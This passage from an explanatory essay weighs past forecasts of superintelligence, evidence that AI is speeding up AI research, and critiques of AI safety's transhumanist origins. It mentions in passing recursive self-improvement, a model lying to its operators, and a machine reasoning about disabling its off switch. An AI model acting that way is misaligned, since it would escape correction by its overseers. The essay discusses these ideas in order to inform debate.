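Vinge gave exact years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) wrote that he still stood by his dates. Bostrom was less committed, explaining in a 2008 postscript that he had only outlined the case for superintelligence by 2033 and that he put its probability below 50 per cent.

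In the Turing test, a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time after five-minute conversations. Kurzweil's 2002 bet about the test with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires two-hour interviews, so it remains unsettled.

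### Why the dates deserved little trust

Rodney Brooks cited Armstrong and Sotala's study when he told everyone to relax. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, 95 of which were about when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year with a 50 per cent chance if the forecaster gave one.

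Experts made 62 of the 95 predictions, and their dates often differed by fifty years. Of the experts' predictions, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 by journalists, writers and other non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Vinge's and Good's forecasts also fall in that range. By Armstrong's method, Vinge's range of dates becomes 2017, 24 years after he wrote, and Good's guess of 1978 was 16 years away.

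Armstrong and Sotala did not find that forecasters tend to predict AI just in time to save themselves from death, as critics sometimes accuse transhumanists of doing. They could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

They thought experts did badly because forecasters didn't find out soon enough whether they were right to learn from their mistakes. They also distinguished progress that comes from steady work, which managers can estimate fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, which they guessed from its age "probably isn't right on the cusp of being solved". An AI helped to prove it fourteen years later. This supports their point that nobody can predict when an insight will come, but it also shows that one can come sooner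 than expected.

Most of the predicted dates were still in the future in 2012, so Armstrong and Sotala could show that the experts contradicted one another, but not which of them were wrong. Their study therefore does not show that AI was far away.

### The hardware trend

Forecasts of computing power were much more accurate. Bostrom estimated that matching the brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. If computers doubled in speed every 12 to 18 months, the best supercomputer would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the lower figure in 2005, and the American supercomputer Summit passed the higher one in 2018.

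Moravec's 1988 forecast used a lower estimate of the brain's speed, 10¹³ operations a second. Supercomputers reached that speed around 2000, about ten years earlier than he forecast. A graphics card for a home computer reached it by 2017, and by 2025 one could do 10¹⁴ operations a second, Moravec's later estimate for the brain. Such cards reach these speeds only when they can do many calculations at once, but brains also work in parallel.

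Vinge had said that if the singularity were not going to happen, he would expect hardware to stop improving in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complicated work of designing it. Individual processors did stop getting much faster at about that time, but engineers kept increasing total computing power by running more of them together.

Having enough hardware did not immediately produce human-level AI. When Blue Gene/L passed the lower estimate, Bostrom noted that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. Vinge had expected a delay because he thought the software would involve many false starts, so that intelligent machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

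Bostrom's forecast about software was partly right. He made what he called "a wild guess" that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough for engineers to copy them. He doubted that backpropagation, the standard way of training artificial neural networks, would work well on large ones. But in 2012 a large network trained by backpropagation won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and companies still train their most capable models this way. Neural networks became the dominant approach in AI around the year he named, but engineers did not first need to work out how the brain learns.

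### What AI can do in late 2026

AI has solved several famous problems this year, including the Riemann hypothesis. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to *Live Science*, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, though a mathematician disputes the credit. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s.

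AI systems can prove theorems that defeated mathematicians for generations, but they are less impressive at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its Claude Fable 5.2, a large improvement for one year, though the model still fell short of the professional on most projects.

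Experts do not agree much more than they did at the time of Armstrong and Sotala's study. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform strong professionals (90th percentile) in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting other events) answered 2047.

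People at the AI companies seem to expect much faster progress. In surveys Anthropic published in October as *The AI expectations gap*, 91 per cent of its responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. These answers don't directly contradict the panel's, since making one great discovery would require far less of AI than doing every office job. Anthropic's staff have seen more of the technology than most people, but they also chose to work at a company that expects it to be transformative. The panel answered in April and May, before the year's most famous proofs, so some of its members may now expect earlier dates.

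### Whether AI is improving itself

Good's intelligence explosion requires that machines help with AI research and that each improvement make the next one sufficiently easier. There is now reasonable evidence that machines help with the research, but not yet that an explosion is under way.

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate combines scores on many tests, mostly of well-defined tasks. Other analyses of the data gave figures from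 1.1 to 2.9.

METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have improved its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. Others cannot easily check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

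The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. AI agents were not good enough then to have caused that speedup. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 might have the same cause as OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. If nostalgebraist is right, each company got a one-time boost from a technique people invented.

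OpenAI's figures for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge quantity of text, show a sharper acceleration. A model's loss measures its errors on text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, using the company's own code as the unseen text. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown instead.

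That ratio partly reflects how slow the earlier period was. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, using computing power it already had. That would produce a sharp bend in the graph without any feedback loop. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend may be partly an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

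Broader measures of ability do not show the same bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December that offers a possible explanation. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing more text as they work, which pretraining loss does not measure. Kaplan, who had published Anthropic's own loss curve the day before, also warns in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error.

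This omission matters for anyone who hopes to prevent an intelligence explosion by limiting pretraining, as Pachocki proposes. Larsen, Lifland and Westover support a limit in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), but they think it plausible that later training alone could turn existing models into superhuman AI researchers.

### Telling a feedback loop from more spending

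A year of faster progress is not enough to identify a feedback loop. Suppose a company used to make one unit of progress a year. If a new technique permanently doubles its pace, it makes 2 units in each of the next three years, or 6 in all. If a feedback loop doubles its pace every year, it makes 2, then 4, then 8, or 14 in all. The two cases differ only from the second year on.

A growing budget can produce either pattern, so researchers would have to compare progress at a fixed level of computing power and staff, and see whether it speeds up each time the company's own AI improves. They could also pick some teams at random to work without AI for several months. Companies are unlikely to agree, because those teams might fall badly behind.

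The work that people still do can also hide a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. If AI did half of all research tasks instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only twice as fast. With 90 per cent of tasks automated it would go ten times as fast, and with 99 per cent a hundred times. Most of the acceleration would come as the last tasks were automated, so a modest effect today is weak evidence about the effect of full automation. In one of METR's *Notes* (2026), Thomas Kwa uses a simple model to forecast 99 per cent automation of AI research in about 2032. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation from METR's assessment puts full self-improvement less than a year away. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year,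 but this does not show that AI could continue the research without people.

The amount of code written is a poor measure of research speed. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code a day as before AI. Kwa argues from this that coding agents have made individual researchers there more than twice as productive, which is still much less than an eightfold gain.

Early forecasters also tended to imagine a machine rewriting its own program. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. An AI that rewrote only its own program would have missed the larger gain. However, an AI might also write or select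 better text. The results may also not apply to the largest companies' models, which may behave differently from small ones.

### The effects, and what each movement needs

Vinge expected automation to reach increasingly high-level work, and the Remote Labor Index supports this. He also predicted "true technological unemployment", which has not arrived on a large scale. Bostrom expected little effective resistance to AI until it approached the human level, when people's fear for their survival might create strong political opposition. The calls for a ban in 2025 and Amodei's plan to slow development fit that description well. Bostrom also thought people would probably build superintelligence anyway, and nobody knows yet whether he was right.

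The larger predictions remain untested because they concern what a superintelligence would do. AI has not cured ageing, uploaded a human mind or ended the human era. A machine's proof in mathematics does not show whether a more capable machine would be kind to people.

The case for AI safety research does not depend on Good's mechanism being right or on superintelligence arriving early. A machine that reached superintelligence through another fifteen years of ordinary research could be just as hard to control as one that improved itself over a weekend. A feedback loop would mainly reduce the time available to prepare. In the example above, progress that once took ten years would take five after a single doubling of pace, but only two and a half if the pace kept doubling every year.

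Most transhumanist aims do not depend on the forecast, but Musk's hope of keeping up with AI does, and faster AI research makes that hope less realistic. Transhumanists who expect AI to end ageing are counting on rapid progress in medicine, and the record contains little evidence either way about that. AI can test a mathematical proof in hours, but designing a drug faster does not shorten a trial that follows patients for five years.

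## Whether the shared origin counts against AI safety

The forecasts have a mixed record, but some critics of AI safety focus more on who made them. These critics argue that AI safety inherited its worries from transhumanists, and that this is a reason to distrust the field.

Nobody seriously disputes that the two movements share a history. Bostrom's 2002 paper introducing the term "existential risk" appeared in the World Transhumanist Association's journal. Whether the movements still share an aim depends on which people and organisations are meant. Even if all of them did, critics would still need to show that the warning about superintelligence is wrong, because people with dubious motives are sometimes right.

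### Safety as a Trojan horse

Mollie Gleiberman, who studied development policy at the University of Antwerp, makes one of the most detailed cases that the shared origin counts against AI safety. In *Effective Altruism* (2023), she calls the effective altruism movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". She argues that by the late 1990s, the Extropians' libertarianism and boundless optimism embarrassed transhumanists who wanted academics and governments to take them seriously, so these transhumanists began to present their programme as humanitarian. Some promised to save lives, for instance by curing ageing, while others warned that new technology might cause human extinction and asked for money to develop it safely.

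Gleiberman thinks the warnings worked better than the promises because people who admit that their project is dangerous look responsible. She calls this inoculation because a small dose of criticism protects the project from a larger one. Effective altruists then attracted donors through malaria-net charities and introduced the most committed donors to AI and the far future. She infers that talk of safety has made superintelligence seem inevitable, so people debate how to build it without asking whether they should.

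One of her main documents is an essay by James Hughes, who was then on the World Transhumanist Association's executive committee. In *The Politics of Transhumanism*, Hughes (2002) urged transhumanists to abandon anarcho-capitalism and support government action to make new technologies safe, effective and fairly distributed. His reason was that public regulation was "the only way to reassure skittish publics", and he expected it to help innovation in the long run even if it caused delays at first.

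The essay shows that a leading transhumanist saw safety as a way to win support. It is much weaker evidence about AI safety, because Hughes was writing about technology policy in general and proposed no alignment research. The chronology doesn't fit well either, since Yudkowsky had published *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001, and the Transhumanist Declaration had already said that it would be tragic if a technological disaster wiped out intelligent life. Hughes praised the Declaration for this and complained that the Extropians generally dismissed such talk.

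Hughes also made fun of the singularity, the idea from which Yudkowsky's work on AI safety began, calling it a "techno-Rapture" for alienated technology enthusiasts. In a draft, he traced the roots of the idea to a longing for the end of the world. Yudkowsky replied in January 2002 that Hughes needed to answer the technical arguments before he explained the belief by religious feeling. People had believed in winged angels long before the Wright brothers, he pointed out, and that was no reason to think aeroplanes couldn't fly. In the version of March 2002, Hughes conceded that the belief rested on rational argument about measurable trends, and used the religious longing to help explain its popularity. The exchange gives no sign that the two men were carrying out a common strategy.

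Gleiberman's evidence about money is better. Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruism, granted $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, whose ChatGPT later set off a race to build larger models. Open Philanthropy also funded safety research by Pieter Abbeel, a roboticist who later co-founded a company that makes warehouse robots. Money given for safety can clearly speed up AI, but that could happen because the funders misjudged the effects of their grants. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy joined OpenAI's board as part of the 2017 grant, which suggests that he hoped to influence a company that would exist anyway.

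She also argues that describing a danger vividly can bring it about, as American fears of a "missile gap" drove the nuclear arms race. AI has followed this pattern to some extent, since Musk says he helped start OpenAI because he was worried about Google. But a warning's effects don't show whether it is true. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, fearing a German atomic bomb, helped start the American project. Germany never came close to having one, but Szilard was right that such a bomb was possible and terribly dangerous.

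Gleiberman wrote that effective altruists consider a ban on superintelligence wrong-headed. Many did, but Yudkowsky had called in *Time* magazine a month earlier for an indefinite worldwide halt to the largest training runs, and he and Soares have campaigned for a ban since. A halt would be an odd thing for him to request if he secretly wanted companies to build superintelligence quickly, and it makes more sense if he wants them to build it later.

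### What "aligned" means

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, thinks the founders of AI safety want exactly that. (Longtermism is the view that improving the very long future is a key moral priority, or the most important one.) The argument in Torres (2026), *AI Safety, Explained*, goes roughly as follows.

1. Early transhumanists wanted a vast posthuman civilisation, and thought they needed superintelligence to reach it.
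2. They saw that the technology might kill everyone, but refused to give it up, as Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had proposed in 2000.
3. Bostrom therefore defined existential risk so that never reaching the posthuman civilisation would also count as a catastrophe.
4. AI safety is the attempt to stop superintelligence from causing an existential catastrophe.
5. So an "aligned" superintelligence is one that creates the posthuman civilisation.

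Torres concludes that the field's ultimate aims, as its founders conceived them, are "broadly pro-extinctionist", because posthumans would take the place of human beings.

Some evidence supports the historical steps. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers anything that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential, and Gleiberman quotes him as saying in 2015 that it would be "a huge tragedy" if people never developed machine intelligence. Soares wrote in 2018 that never building it would be comparable to being wiped out by it. He now supports a ban, so his earlier view of a permanent ban is relevant to others who support one.

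Step 5 does not follow from the others, because an AI can avoid causing a catastrophe without creating a utopia. A superintelligence that found a cure for malaria and then shut down permanently when people told it to would be aligned in the ordinary sense, even though nobody had become posthuman. The word "extinction" is also misleading here, since it fits a machine killing people much better than a change they might choose for themselves over several generations.

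*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) suggests a useful way to limit the charge against AI safety. Nearly everyone accepts the concept of justice, but people have different conceptions of what it requires. AI safety could likewise be a concept that most people accept, with Bostrom's version as one conception of it. Torres has a reasonable case against Bostrom's conception, but a researcher who tests whether a model lies to its operators doesn't have to hold that conception.

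### The TESCREAL label

Torres developed the historical argument with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (which hopes to spread intelligence through the universe), rationalism (the community around *LessWrong*), effective altruism and longtermism. They made the argument in a 2024 paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces as an answer to why companies want to build human-level AI.

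Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind this goal descend from Anglo-American eugenics. They say transhumanists kept the eugenicists' prejudices and habit of ranking people by intelligence, but replaced breeding with new technology. They also argue that the resulting AI systems harm marginalised people and concentrate power, while companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability. An email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians list in the 1990s gives their argument some support. It used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologised for the email in January 2023 and said he repudiated it.

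The ancestry is real, but critics can't simply extend it from transhumanism to the warning about AI. The warning depends on whether a machine could outdo people at things like research, persuasion and breaking into computers, and whether its makers could control what it did with those abilities, not on IQ or any ranking of human beings. Someone who fears superintelligence could agree with Gebru and Torres that engineers should build systems for well-defined tasks, which they can test properly, and stop trying to build a machine that does everything.

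Ozy Brennan asks in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* whether the label tells us anything. It covers people with opposing views on AI risk. Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, noted that the investor Marc Andreessen had put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. Four months later Andreessen published a manifesto that listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas he considered enemies of progress. He called any deaths that faster AI could have prevented a form of murder. The label also covers Yudkowsky, who wants AI companies shut down.

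Gebru and Torres could answer that people who share a tradition often fight bitterly over it, as Catholics and Protestants did. That is true, and the TESCREAL label does help explain why Andreessen and Yudkowsky both expect AI to transform the world. But it doesn't predict whether someone wants to build superintelligence or ban it, which is what a government needs to know. The label has also become looser. In September 2026, Torres wrote that a TESCREAList is "just someone who accepts the Silicon Valley worldview".

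Hughes, whose essay Gleiberman uses as evidence, opposes the label. He and the researcher Eli Sennesh have written that it resembles a conspiracy theory, and they were still arguing against it on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025). They want the political left to have its own futurism. Some technology enthusiasts attack AI safety for the opposite reason. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy describe a critic who calls the field neo-Luddite and blames it for standing in the way of immortality.

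*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, written by a defender of effective altruism, applies the critics' own method to them. It traces their language about false utopias to twentieth-century Christian arguments over whether people could build God's kingdom on Earth. Even if this history is accurate, it doesn't refute Gebru and Torres. Nearly every idea has some embarrassing origins, and readers who wouldn't dismiss the critics on these grounds should apply the same standard to AI safety.

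### Who gains from the warning

James O'Sullivan focuses more on the present effects of talk about superintelligence than on its origin, and calls such talk an "apparatus of power". Altman and Musk have both warned that AI could be catastrophic while building it as fast as they can. O'Sullivan argues that these warnings make them look like reluctant guardians who need huge investments and little regulation. Meanwhile, he says, governments neglect warehouse workers whose movements are dictated by algorithms. One of his examples is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, which mentioned discrimination and labour but put its firmest duties on companies training the largest models.

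In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Nathalie Maréchal (2026) points to SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June and is worth more than $2 trillion. Its pitch to investors relied heavily on the claim that the AI industry is close to creating AI more intelligent than any person. Maréchal thinks the claim comes from an "AI cult" whose stranger beliefs, such as uploading minds and replacing humans, politicians are too embarrassed to discuss. She infers that people who ignore those beliefs will misunderstand what the billionaires are trying to do.

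Both are right that a company head who talks about superintelligence may be selling something. That justifies checking the claim against test results and discounting the speaker's confidence. It doesn't justify dismissing the danger, because many people who warn about it would gain nothing if SpaceX's shares rose, and some want governments to close the business down. The executive order also fits O'Sullivan's argument poorly, since its firmest requirements fell on the companies he says talk of superintelligence protects. Those companies may still have benefited, because large companies can afford to comply more easily than small rivals can.

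Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of the claim about distraction in three online experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Some participants read headlines about AI destroying humanity, while others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. The results concern the public and don't show how ministers or foundations divide their time and money, which is where O'Sullivan thinks much of the damage occurs.

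### Roots outside transhumanism

The critics' history is less damaging because not every argument in AI safety came from transhumanists. In 1960 Norbert Wiener worried about machines with the wrong purpose, though he did not expect superintelligence. In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, published a paper about programs that carry out tasks on a user's computer. In one of its examples, a program told to free up disk space deletes irreplaceable files. "The First Law of Robotics" proposed rules that would let a user forbid a program to disturb certain things, or require it to put them back afterwards. Etzioni later became a well-known sceptic about the danger from superintelligence.

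Weld and Etzioni's deleted files are an example of a negative side effect, and they described them nine years before Bostrom described a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. This complicates the usual account of where AI safety came from. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace the field to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and they link negative side effects, one of its standard technical problems, to Bostrom's paperclip story.

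"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) gave the problem its present name and set out five problems for machine learning researchers. Its main example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way. The paper argued that researchers could study such accidents without imagining a superintelligence. But three of its six authors already had ties to Yudkowsky. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt had met him in 2013 to discuss MIRI's strategy, and Paul Christiano had written a paper with him.

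Other supposedly independent sources are similarly mixed. In 2008–09 the main American association of AI researchers held a panel on the field's long-term future. Its members doubted there would be an intelligence explosion but still wanted more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems. Eric Horvitz convened the panel partly because he thought computer scientists should respond to public talk of the singularity.

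Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig asked "What if we do succeed?" at the end of their 1995 AI textbook, and a later edition discussed Yudkowsky's Friendly AI. In April 2014, according to a timeline in Pueyo, Russell published a widely noticed warning with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Soon afterwards, Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn, who also funded MIRI, and others started the Future of Life Institute. Musk gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial.

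Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the hardest to explain as products of transhumanism. They had spent decades developing neural networks and had good professional reasons to be proud of the result. In 2023, after language models had improved much faster than they expected, both began to warn the public that AI could cause human extinction. Hinton left Google that May so that he could speak freely. He was worried partly because thousands of copies of a digital network can each learn something different and share it almost at once, which brains can't do. Both men had heard the older arguments, but they weren't convinced until they saw the new models.

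By 2021 people had two distinct reasons to work on AI safety. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) identifies them as the long-standing fear of a technological singularity and the recent spread of machine learning into critical infrastructure. An engineer who joined the field for the second reason may never have read any Extropian writing.

### When an origin is evidence

The shared origin matters most when experts ask readers to trust their judgement. Few readers can assess the technical case themselves, so they reasonably take some notice when experts are worried. They should take less notice if those experts would have said the same thing even if there were no danger.

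odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it isn't)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would be catastrophic, or odds of 1 to 9. A group with no stake would warn of the danger 60 per cent of the time if it were real and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. Its warning multiplies the odds by six, raising the reader's estimate to 40 per cent. A group committed to the idea from the start might warn 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 80 per cent of the time if it were not. Its warning raises the estimate only to 11 per cent.

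A reader who learns that the experts belonged to the committed group should therefore go back from 40 per cent to about 11. The discovery removes most of the support their opinion provided, but it doesn't take the estimate below the original 10 per cent. It also doesn't affect arguments that readers can check for themselves, such as the calculation of when a machine would do better by disabling its off switch.

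A person's history can make their warning more credible. In 1996 Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, which gave him strong reasons to overlook its dangers. He changed his mind within a few years, when doing so brought little money or fame. A critic could reply that the new view made him more important than the old one would have. That may be true, but he could hardly have known it in 2002.

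Funding is a more serious problem. Gleiberman lists more than a dozen organisations working on AI risk that took money from effective altruist donors, including university centres at Berkeley and Cambridge. When the same few donors pay for much of a field, people who think the risk is small are less likely to enter it or to stay. Agreement among researchers who learned the argument from the same books and depend on the same donors is weaker evidence than agreement among researchers who reached their views independently.

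AI safety researchers also work mostly with one another. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics (research on harms such as discrimination) from twelve conference venues between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two. The fields still overlap, since about half of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both. Co-authorship also doesn't show what researchers believe about posthumans.

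Asking AI researchers in general is a better check on the warning. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, most of whom do not specialise in safety. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly, for example through human extinction. That figure may be somewhat too high, because Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, is on Gleiberman's list and most of the people invited did not reply. Even so, the survey shows that the worry has spread well beyond the people who started it.

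An origin can also narrow the questions that researchers ask, even if their answers are correct. In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro (2026) argue that AI safety's roots in eugenics help explain why the field pays so little attention to racism. They used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. The share of papers on safety grew from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. Of 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none made it a central subject. Harms that affect society directly were mentioned in 11 per cent of safety papers, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers.

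The finding about race partly follows from the method. Each paper could go into only one category, and Silva and Oduro defined ethics to include discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias would normally count as ethics. Race was also a rare topic in general. Outside the three ethics conferences, about one paper in 600 focused on it. At that rate, about four of the safety papers would be expected to focus on race, but none did. To show that the eugenic ancestry is responsible, the researchers would need to compare AI safety with a similar technical field that lacks it, such as computer security. If security papers ignore race just as much, the habits of engineers are a better explanation.

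The field's narrow definition of safety matters, whatever its cause, because companies use it to decide when they must act. Silva and Oduro report that most of the leading developers' safety frameworks have thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for racial discrimination. They quote Hinton as saying that replacement by digital intelligence is a more serious threat than bias. Even if he is right, that is no reason to leave discrimination out. The chipmaker NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee.
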